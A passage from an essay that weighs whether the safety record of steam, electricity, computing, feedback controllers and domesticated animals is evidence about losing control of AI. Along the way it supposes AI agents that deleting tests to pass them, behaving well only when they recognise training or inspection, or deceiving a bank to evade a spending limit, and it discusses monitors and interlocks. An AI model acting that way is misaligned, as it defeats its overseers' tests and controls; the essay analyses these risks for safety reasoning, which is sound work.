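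The more modest claim, that having no goals was enough to keep past technologies safe, still makes their record much weaker evidence about AI. If the hilltop houses also had levees, their dry floors would not show that the levees worked, because the water never reached the levees. Similarly, if engines stayed under control simply because they had no goals, inspectors and regulators never had to restrain a machine that worked against them, so their success with engines would be little evidence about whether they could.

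A wildfire has no goals, and the Morris worm had none in the demanding sense, yet both can get out of the control of the people who start them. So the lack of goals was, at most, enough to make past technologies safe when combined with other conditions.

The record could also be evidence of danger if it showed that technologies had been harder to control the more goal-directed they were. Extending that trend to AI would be a reason for alarm, although the same caution about extrapolation would apply. One computer worm is not enough to establish such a trend.

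### A calculation with invented numbers

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

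The same formula works for the record of past technologies. Let X be a loss of control over AI on the scale of a civilisation, and let w be the probability that the causes of past safety also hold for AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the record alone suggests a risk of 1%, and that an estimate made without the record is 20%. Then

risk = 1% × w + 20% × (1 − w)

| w | Risk if the causes hold, weighted | Risk if they do not, weighted | Total risk |
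|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 18.0% | 18.1% |

If the record is no evidence, w is 0 and the risk is 20%. If it is weaker evidence than it looks, w is between 0 and 1. No value of w gives a risk above 20%, so anyone who thinks the risk from AI is higher than that needs a separate argument.

Even for someone who is 80% confident that the old causes still hold, most of the total risk comes from the possibility that they don't. A better record would barely lower the total. If the risk estimated from the record were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total for someone who is 50% confident (w = 0.5) would fall only from 10.5% to about 10%.

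Evidence about goal-directed things can change w. Take two hypotheses, that goallessness explains the safety of past technologies and that causes which AI shares explain it, and start at even odds, so that w = 0.5. Now suppose that some goal-directed class turns out to have stayed under control. If the shared causes explain past safety, they would probably work on this class too, so the result had a probability of, say, 0.9. If goallessness explains it, the class lacked that protection but might have had another, so the probability was perhaps 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the shared causes becomes

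(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

With w at 0.64, the risk falls from 10.5% to about 7.8%.

The figure of 0.5 reflects the assumption that goallessness is not necessary for safety. If it were necessary, the figure would be 0, and one safe class would rule the hypothesis out. If the class had escaped control, the effect would have been larger than the effect of its staying safe. The probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.5, w would have fallen to about 0.17, and the risk would have risen to 16.8%.

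### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the two explanations as alternatives, but causes can act together. Mill contrasts mechanical forces, which each still contribute their own effect when combined, with hydrogen and oxygen, which make water only in combination. If safeguards work like forces, AI loses the protection that came from having no goals but keeps the other protections. But if inspection works only on machines that cannot recognise an inspector, AI could be inspected as much as boilers were without becoming any safer.

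The cases are also few, and they depend on one another. With the same probabilities, a second safe class would reduce the risk to 5.5% and a third to 3.8%, but only if the classes were independent. Animals and corporations are subject to the same governments and courts. If both have stayed under control, it may be for the same reason, and the second case would then add little evidence to the first.

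Bayes' rule describes how to respond to new information, but an analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, usually draws on what people already know. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI already knows about dogs and companies, and may have allowed for them in their starting estimate.

Finally, the inputs are judgements. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It argues that risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and have to use them whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. Ord and colleagues also expect only crude estimates, but think these are enough to change how people see some risks.

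In this example the total depends most on the 20% estimate, which doesn't come from the record. At w = 0.5, someone who replaced it with 2% would get a total of 1.5%, and someone who replaced it with 50% would get 25.5%. Their totals would differ by a factor of 17 even if they agreed completely about electricity. A good independent argument that people can control AI, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions can withhold power from it, would lower the 20% estimate even if the record of past technologies were irrelevant.

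## Other explanations of why engines, electricity and computers stayed safe

Engines, power grids and computers may have stayed under control for reasons other than their lack of goals. For example, they spread slowly and needed people to run them. Such an explanation counts against the objection only if it would also have kept machines with goals under control. It must also be true of AI today to reassure us about AI.

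### Slow diffusion

A technology that takes decades to spread gives people time to find its faults before many depend on it. Electrification is the standard example. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motor in an American factory to about 1883. By 1899, motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light (David, 1990). The motors' share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

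Cost was the main reason for the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Giving each machine its own motor brought a larger gain, but it rarely paid to scrap a serviceable factory to do this. When owners built new plants in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year, after some three decades below 1%.

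None of this depended on motors having no goals. An owner with a working steam plant would have had the same reason to wait even if the motors had goals.

AI is spreading faster than motors did, but how much faster depends on the measure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. By early October it was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's figures. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about using AI to produce goods or services and now asks about using it in any business function.

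People who think AI is still spreading slowly can point out that, nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, three quarters of American businesses report not using it. Most of the others use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% used it only to assist with tasks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily. Firms have also become good at predicting their own use. The news site TechInformed, reporting on a U.S. government working paper, says that just over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

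In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Historians measure electrification by share of horsepower, which is more like the share of work hours than the share of adults who have used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

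The case for fast diffusion starts from the size of the firms that have adopted AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026. These firms are under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. Allen also cites a survey of executives in which firms employing 78% of the labour force had adopted AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of the businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives what appears to be the same figure as a share of "all businesses", but Ramp's customers are not a representative sample.

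Allen probably overstates how much the surveys differ because some count firms and others count workers. He thinks this is the main reason, but when the Census researchers weighted their 18% figure by employment, they got 32%, which closes only about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. The rest presumably comes from how the surveys word their questions and who answers them. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

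What firms let AI do matters more for control than how many firms use it. These surveys count a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot the same as one whose AI agents can move money. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026, and only 18% of those using AI used AI agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). These graduates are not typical small-business owners either, but the figure suggests that the riskier uses are still spreading slowly. But slow diffusion does not help if the failure happens at the first organisation to use a new system, which is usually its developer.

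### Failures that people could learn from

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argues that people usually become safer by making mistakes and recovering from them rather than by trying to prevent every mistake. This works if people can survive each failure, see it, and work out what went wrong.

Steamboats on American rivers met these conditions. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi estimate that boiler explosions fell from 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.002 in 1860, a drop of 97%. Travel grew about 55-fold over that period, so the number of explosions rose slightly, from about four a year to about six. The yearly rates are erratic because there were so few explosions, but they show a clear downward trend.

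Most of the boiler explosions happened at or near docks. Boats kept up steam while they stopped for passengers, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when it did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Shortly before 1852, many owners fitted a separate pump. Crews had long known that low water was dangerous, but not why. One theory was that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this by experiment in the 1830s.

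The doctor pump went on working because boilers did not react to it. Trial and error works less well on something that does react. If a farmer uses the same insecticide every year, the insects that survive it breed, and the insecticide gradually stops working. Training an AI system out of a bad behaviour may remove the behaviour, or it may teach the system to avoid it only when somebody could notice. Both results can look the same in a test. So trial and error depends partly on the failing system having no goals.

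Trial and error also depends on surviving the error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that people need to anticipate problems when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. Trial and error made steamboats safer and should work on most faults in AI. But it can't be the main reason that no past technology escaped human control on the scale of a civilisation, because people had no such failures to learn from.

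### Insurance, liability and codes

Congress first regulated steamboat boilers in 1838. The law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and boat owners paid them five dollars per inspection. Langlois and colleagues find no effect on explosions. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and allowed them to license engineers. In 1853 the explosion rate was 0.0022 per million person-miles, compared with a projected 0.0095 if the earlier trend had continued. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, much closer to the actual 0.0022, so the law seems mostly to have sped up a decline that was already happening.

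On 27 April 1865, three of the four boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,500 people, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. By one estimate, steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848. The worst disaster killed nearly half that many, and it came when boilers were safer per mile than ever.

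The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. They reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections. In January 1871 the company's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a report that HackerNoon (2023) reprinted. Progress was slow. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that, by the company's count, 170 boilers had exploded in 1880 and killed 259 people.

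On 20 March 1905, an overworked boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the four-storey building collapsed (City of Brockton, *The Grover Disaster*, 2018). The explosion killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted rules for boilers, and in 1914 ASME produced a general code despite some manufacturers' objections to its pressure limits. Parts of that code are now law in 49 states. According to ACHR News, boilers and pressure vessels killed 127 people in the ten years to about 2001, or fewer than 13 a year.

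Insurers did much the same for electricity. William Merrill, an engineer who inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, used insurers' money the next year to set up a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters' Laboratories. In 1897 insurers, engineers and others agreed on the first National Electrical Code, which replaced several conflicting sets of wiring rules.

Insurance and liability work by changing what the owner does, so they can work whether or not the machine has goals. The tests depend partly on the machine having no goals, since a machine with goals might recognise that it is being tested. Liability requires an owner who can pay. The 1838 law made steamboat owners liable for damages, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money. AI developers are far richer, but none could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that critics fear.

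Insurers and courts can pressure firms that sell or use AI. But insurers base prices on past losses, and AI models change so often that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Many users also have few rules of their own. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

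Codes explain why boilers kill so few people today, but they came too late to explain why steam never escaped human control. Thousands of boilers exploded in the nearly fifty years between the *Sultana* disaster and the ASME code, and each explosion harmed only the people nearby.

### Reach and copying

A boiler explosion damages only what its blast and fire reach, and ASME describes the consequences of the nineteenth-century explosions as "locally focused". Breakdowns were local too. According to Devine, a broken line shaft stopped production in one room or at most one factory. A faulty machine could not copy itself, so the same fault appeared elsewhere only if somebody built another machine with it.

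Electricity weakened the limit on how far one failure could reach. On 9 November 1965, a wrongly set relay at a power station in Ontario started a blackout that left about 30 million people in Canada and the United States without power. Computing removed much of the limit on copying, as the Morris worm showed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Engineers restored power within about 13 hours in 1965 and most of the computers within days in 2024.

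Physical limits would also hold back a machine with goals. They explain much of the safety record of steam, but they can't explain why people kept control of computing, which was by then largely free of them. The 2024 failure spread around the world, and people still reversed it. It helped that the faulty update did nothing to stop engineers from removing it, which gives the objection some support.

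These limits protect people from AI even less. A trained model is a file, so a flaw in it is in every copy that customers use. The most capable models need expensive chips, most of which are in large data centres, so a stolen or escaped file isn't much use by itself, but smaller models run on ordinary computers.

### The need for people

Steam-powered factories needed constant attention. A large one had thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and thousands of drip oilers that workers filled and adjusted every day. Such a factory would stop soon after people left it. Electricity needed less attention, but people could still stop it by refusing to work, and the power grid had no way to bargain with them. When British coal miners cut the supply of fuel to power stations, the government restricted most businesses to three days of electricity a week from January to March 1974.

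Dependence on human operators also caused many accidents. Steamboat engineers often had as little as three months' training, and human error was still the leading cause of boiler accidents in the figures ACHR News reports. Owners therefore have a good reason to automate a machine, but automation also removes the people who could have stopped it.

A machine with goals would still depend on its operators, but it might be able to pay, persuade or deceive them, which no steam engine could do. So the protection of needing operators depends partly on machines having no goals. AI now has only some of this protection. AI agents can complete long tasks without anyone approving each step, but people still make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. If enough of them stopped working, AI would stop too, though perhaps not before a fast-moving failure had caused damage.

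### Luck and observer selection

Perhaps people were simply lucky. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, since his superiors might also have doubted it. But if his decision did help prevent a nuclear war, computing's good record is partly due to luck.

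A short record is weak evidence against luck. If each technology has the same probability p of ending in catastrophe, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that n technologies all turn out safe is

P(all safe) = (1 − p)^n

Steam, electricity and computing are only three cases. Even if each had a 50% chance of turning out unsafe, all three would be safe one time in eight. With 20 technologies, if each had more than a 14% chance of being unsafe, all of them would be safe less than one time in twenty. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many separate technologies one counts. David and Wright worry that lists of general-purpose technologies, which now include the waterwheel and the laser, have become too long for every item to be a separate revolution. Counting cases also leaves out what people know about how the machines work, which is a better reason than the track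 record for thinking that a steam engine will not take over the world.

Observer selection is a different problem. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any record that people can consult is free of such cases. Let C be a record without extinction and S the fact that somebody survives to read it. Then

P(C | S, high risk) = P(C | S, low risk) = 1

The clean record is equally likely either way, so by itself it can't tell people whether the risk was high or low.

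The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests a reply. A prisoner who survives because fifty expert marksmen all miss could not have observed his death, but he can still reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. Likewise, human survival may be evidence that the risks were low, because survival is more likely if they were. Philosophers disagree about how to treat such cases. The problem also applies only to extinction, because survivors would have recorded a loss of control that killed half of humanity or left everyone alive but powerless, and no such record exists.

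### The causes compared

Steam engines are weak evidence that past technologies stayed under control because they had no goals. They affected only what was near them and needed constant attention, so people would probably have kept control of them even if they had had goals. Computing is better evidence, because programs came to run unattended and copy themselves across the world, and people still managed to correct them. The entries below are judgements, and those about AI could change quickly.

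| Cause | Did it depend on the technology having no goals? | Does it hold for AI in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | No | Partly. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but adoption is faster than it was for electricity, and developers use new systems first. |
| Local, visible, survivable failures | Partly. Corrections last longer when the system does not react to them. | For most faults, but not for hidden or unsurvivable ones. |
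| Insurance, liability and codes | Partly. Owners respond to costs either way, but tests assume that the machine does not recognise them. | Partly. Firms are liable, but there are few loss records and AI models change quickly. |
| Physical limits on reach and copying | No | Weakly. Models are easy to copy, but the most capable ones need scarce chips. |
| Need for human operators | Partly. Machines without goals could not bargain with operators or deceive them. | For chips, power and repairs, but less and less for individual steps. |
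| Luck and observer selection | No | Neither gives any protection. |

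## Feedback control systems: machines that pursue a target

Engines, power grids and computers had no goals in the demanding sense, so their record can't show whether goals would have made them dangerous. Feedback controllers are a better test. Each has a target and corrects deviations from it, usually without anyone approving the corrections. They have also been in use for a long time, with more than 75,000 steam-engine governors in England by 1868, according to the University of Illinois' *Feedback Control*.

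### How a controller works

A feedback controller has a set point, which is the value somebody wants, such as a room temperature of 20°C. It repeatedly measures the actual value, calculates the difference from the set point (the error), and makes a correction that depends on the error.

James Watt's governor did this mechanically. The engine turned a shaft with hinged, weighted arms. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine. When the engine slowed too much, the arms dropped and the valve opened again.

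The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), showed that a device of this kind never quite holds the speed. The machine settles at

speed = V + (P − R) / F

where V is the set point, P is the driving power, R is the resistance and F is the strength of the correction. If P exceeds R by 10 units and F is 5, the engine runs 2 units too fast. This is because the arms have to stay raised to keep the valve partly closed, and they stay raised only while the engine runs fast. Maxwell called these devices moderators. He kept the word "governor" for machines that go on increasing the correction for as long as any error remains, and so return to exactly the set point. By that definition, as the Clerk Maxwell Foundation points out, Watt's governor was only a moderator.

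The same loop now runs in many other machines. An autopilot compares the altimeter reading with the altitude the pilot selected and moves the control surfaces on the tail. A chemical plant may have hundreds of loops, each measuring a temperature, pressure or flow and adjusting a valve. The North American power grid has a set point of 60 hertz. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and governors respond by letting more steam or water into the turbines.

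### When the correction makes the error grow

A stronger correction leaves a smaller error in Maxwell's formula, so it is tempting to make the correction as strong as possible. But a correction that is too strong can make things worse. Suppose a heating and cooling system checks a room once a minute and changes the temperature by k times the error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If the room starts 3 degrees too warm, the errors are:

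| k | Error at each check, in degrees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3, 4.5, 6.75, 10.1 | The error grows steadily |
| 0.5 | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.4 | The error shrinks steadily |
| 1.5 | 3, −1.5, 0.75, −0.4 | The temperature swings, then settles |
| 2.5 | 3, −4.5, 6.75, −10.1 | The swings grow |

With k at 2.5, the system cools a room that is 3 degrees too warm by 7.5 degrees, leaving it 4.5 degrees too cold. It then heats the room by 11.25 degrees, leaving it 6.75 degrees too warm. The temperature settles only if k is between 0 and 2. A negative k means the system is connected backwards, so it heats a room that is already too warm.

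Maxwell listed the same four kinds of disturbance and wrote that a good governor allows only the two that die away. He had a real example of growing swings in the governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built to steady the spinning coil in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance (as the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* explains). Adjusting it could make the correction faster and faster, until the governor went into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

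For this governor, Maxwell found that the motion is stable if

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

M and B measure how hard it is to change the rotation of the machine and of the governor's moving part, respectively. F is how strongly the governor responds to the machine's speed, G is how strongly it brakes the machine, and Y is the friction that damps the governor's movement. If M, B, F and Y are all 1, the machine is stable when G is below 2. Doubling the friction raises that limit to 6, so Maxwell recommended hanging the governor's weight in a thick liquid. He could solve only the simpler cases completely, and Edward Routh found the general condition for stability in 1876.

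A controller with a harmless target, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, can still become unstable, so that the temperature swings further and further from the target. But the swings stop growing when the equipment reaches its limits, because a heater can't do more than run at full power. An unstable controller is also failing at its own target, and anyone can switch it off. Critics who worry about AI mostly fear a system that succeeds at its target in a way nobody wanted and prevents people from stopping it.

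### The safety record of airliners

Commercial aviation relies heavily on feedback controllers and has an excellent safety record. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. From 2021 to 2025, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. At the more recent rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 15,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

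It is hard to say how much of this is due to control systems. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing generations of aircraft. The fourth generation, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, has flight-envelope protection, in which computers limit the pilot's commands so that, for example, the aircraft cannot climb so steeply that it stalls. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the ten-year average is 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for fourth-generation jets and between 0.12 and 0.14 for the third generation. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports a larger difference for fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight. Their rate is 91% lower in the fourth generation, which Airbus attributes partly to flight-envelope protection.

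Airbus counted 35.2 million jet flights in 2025. At these rates, there would have been about three more fatal accidents that year if all of those flights had been on third-generation aircraft instead of fourth-generation ones. Some of that difference probably comes from other improvements in newer aircraft and from the airlines that can afford them. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, and it left out the crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. But third-generation aircraft have autopilots too, so the comparison doesn't count any safety those added.

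How airlines operate their aircraft also matters. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while other airlines had 2.55. That gap is proportionally almost as large as the one between the two generations of jets, though audited airlines may also fly newer aircraft.

In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, made up of American regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, concluded that automated flight systems had contributed significantly to safety. It also credited pilot training, procedures and the collection of safety data. The group found that pilots often deal with risks before they become accidents, and that the aviation system depends on them to do so. Control systems have therefore contributed substantially to aviation safety, though nobody has measured exactly how much, and they did so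 with trained people in the cockpit.

### What keeps controllers safe

A thermostat has a narrow target, a single number, and its actuators (the parts that let a controller affect the world) can only switch equipment on and off. Holding ice against the sensor would bring the reading down to 20 degrees as surely as cooling the room would, but a thermostat can't do that. If it could move objects and search for ways to lower the reading, the same target would be less harmless.

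Engineers can also often prove that a controller is stable before they switch it on, as Maxwell did for Jenkin's governor. But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the sensor is faulty, the controller will steer towards the wrong state, as flight software did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

For this reason, engineers add interlocks, which are separate devices that shut the equipment down or make it safe if the controller fails. The safety valve on a boiler, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller is doing. The valve has to be independent of the controller, because if both relied on the same pressure gauge, one broken gauge would disable both.

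### The blackout of August 2003

Protective devices can bring down a whole system even when each one works as designed. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

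The trouble began in Ohio, where power lines touched trees that the utility had not trimmed. Each line that failed shifted its load onto others. At six minutes past four, a relay disconnected a major line that had no fault. This type of relay divides the voltage on the line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally means a fault, but a very heavy load can also produce one. Over the next five minutes, similar relays disconnected another thirteen important lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote, "All of these relays operated according to their settings."

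If the relays had left the overloaded lines connected, some might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before they sagged into something below them. Operators could have used that time to cut off some customers and keep power on for the rest. The Task Force thought cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the first of these relays acted might have prevented the blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area the blackout affected, but Cleveland and Akron had no automatic system to make the cut.

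The grid had another automatic defence, which the north-eastern region had adopted after the 1965 blackout. When the frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz, relays began to disconnect customers in blocks to bring demand back down to supply. New York alone disconnected 10,648 megawatts of demand this way. But power stations had their own relays to protect the generators from damage, and many of these were not coordinated with the system that disconnected customers. Generators shut down while that system was still reducing demand to match their output. In all, at least 265 power stations went offline.

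For several minutes nobody could stop the cascade. This was a loss of control, and it came from devices whose targets were all harmless. Testing each relay against its own settings would not have revealed the problem. AI agents could fail in a similar way if many firms deploy them and each firm tests only its own. But the relays did not hinder the people who restored the power, and they helped the restart by keeping the generators in good condition.

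### Operators who lose their skills

When a controller fails, a person usually has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when something goes wrong.

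Manual skill fades without practice. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level, while beginners overshoot and swing around the target, much like a controller with too large a k. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may be a beginner again, and has to take over when the process is already behaving strangely. They may also not know what the process has been doing recently. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this.

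Monitoring a controller is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Controllers can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly develops a leak, for example, the controller opens a valve a little further each day, and the pressure looks normal until the valve can't open any further. If a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to check those decisions.

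Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. She thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that the process should not be built if nobody can provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Her paper is mostly an argument, though it draws on other people's experiments. Thirty years later, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG found several of the same problems among airline pilots. The pilots had weaknesses in manual flying, including recovery from stalls, and sometimes relied too much on automation or hesitated to intervene. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her idea beyond automation to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are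 meant to solve.

Flying has still become safer, so any loss of skill has not cancelled out the other improvements. But airlines put two pilots in the cockpit and train their crews in simulators. Many of the workers whom Narayanan and Kapoor expect to control AI may get no such practice. If so, they could be formally in charge of an AI system but unable to take over from it.

### What this record says about AI agents

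The record of feedback controllers disproves the simplest version of the objection, that any machine with a target is dangerous. People have used these controllers for generations and have been able to switch off, repair or redesign the ones that failed.

Critics can reply that controllers plan only in a limited way, if at all, and don't model their operators. Many oil refineries use a method called model predictive control, in which a computer simulates how the process would respond to different valve movements, chooses the best sequence, makes the first move and then calculates again. This is planning, though over a narrow range of actions. But the simulation covers temperatures and flows, not the people in the control room, so the controller can't plan around them.

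The claim about modelling operators is therefore the stronger part of the reply. Ferreira adds that feedback explains how a system keeps to a target, but not how it would choose between several targets or determine whether it has authority to act. He wants people to build personal assistants that, unlike a thermostat, would estimate the condition of the person they serve. He would require every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

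Controllers should therefore change the estimate of the risk from AI very little. The earlier calculation with invented numbers assumed that, if goallessness explained past safety, a goal-directed class would still have a probability of 0.5 of staying under control. But thermostats have no goals in the demanding sense, so critics would have expected them to be safe. If the probability is 0.85 instead, the chance that causes which AI shares explain the record becomes

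(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.45 / 0.875 ≈ 0.51

and the risk falls only from 10.5% to about 10.2%, instead of to 7.8%.

The safeguards on controllers could still be useful for AI agents, but agents have only some of them. An agent's target is rarely narrow. A user who asks an agent to make a program pass its tests wants a working program, but the agent could also meet the request by deleting the tests. No one has a stability proof for an AI agent, because no one can write equations for how it will respond to everything it might read. Developers test agents instead, but the tests cover only some of the situations an agent will meet.

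Limiting an agent's actuators is easier. An agent that can edit only one folder and has no internet access can't do much damage elsewhere, though it is less useful than one that can browse the web and run any program.

Agents can have interlocks too, such as a spending limit or a separate program that monitors for forbidden actions. If the monitor uses the same AI model as the agent, both may make the same mistake, so it is less independent than a safety valve. A spending limit enforced by a bank is more independent, because the agent can't remove it by changing files on its own computer. But unlike a thermostat, an agent could try to get around the limit by deceiving the bank or finding another source of money.

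## Domesticated animals and biological control agents

An engineer chooses a thermostat's target, but dogs got their appetites from evolution, and people put them to work anyway. AI agents fall somewhere between the two. Developers reward the behaviour they want during training, but they don't write the resulting goals themselves and can't reliably identify them by inspecting the finished model.

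Animals are also a harder test than thermostats because some adapt to the people who control them. A dog that has learned not to take food from the table may wait until its owner leaves the room, and some horses learn to unbolt their stable doors. This is close to having a goal in the demanding sense, where a system treats the people who might stop it as obstacles.

### Breeding for tameness

The best-known evidence about how domestication works comes from an experiment on silver foxes from fur farms, which the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in the Soviet Union in 1959. He was testing his idea that people had domesticated animals mainly by breeding the tamest ones, and that the other differences between dogs and wolves followed from this. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the experiment after he died in 1985.

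The experimenters held out a gloved hand to each fox and watched what it did. Most were aggressive, frightened or both, but a few came closer to explore. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the tamest 10% or so of each generation became the parents of the next. The experimenters did not train the foxes, and they limited the foxes' contact with people so that any change would come from breeding.

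Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of the fox pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and was at least 70% when she wrote. The tame foxes had far less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, according to *Being a Dog*. Some also had floppy ears and curly tails.

The foxes' ancestors had lived on Canadian fur farms for about 50 years before the experiment began, and *Being a Dog* describes them as already selected for docility. So the experiment does not show that ten generations would be enough to tame a wild fox. Biologists also disagree about the changes in the foxes' ears and tails. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a common "domestication syndrome" problematic, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication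 syndrome* argues for the cause in its title. But this disagreement hardly matters for control, because breeding for tameness did produce tamer foxes.

Domestication seems to leave an animal's basic drives in place. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reviews comparisons between farm animals and their wild relatives, and finds that domestication mostly changes how much it takes to trigger a behaviour. Farmed pigs are less watchful than wild boar but still want to build nests. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer but were still as keen to perch and bathe in dust.

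Training might affect AI in a similar way, making an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing the tendency behind it. The comparison is loose, since training changes a model's internal workings far more directly than breeding changes a fox's brain. The foxes' tameness was also easier to trust, because a fox that approached the glove did not know that its behaviour would decide whether it had pups, and so had no reason to pretend. An AI system that models its trainers could behave well because it recognises that it is being trained.

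### Fences and slaughter

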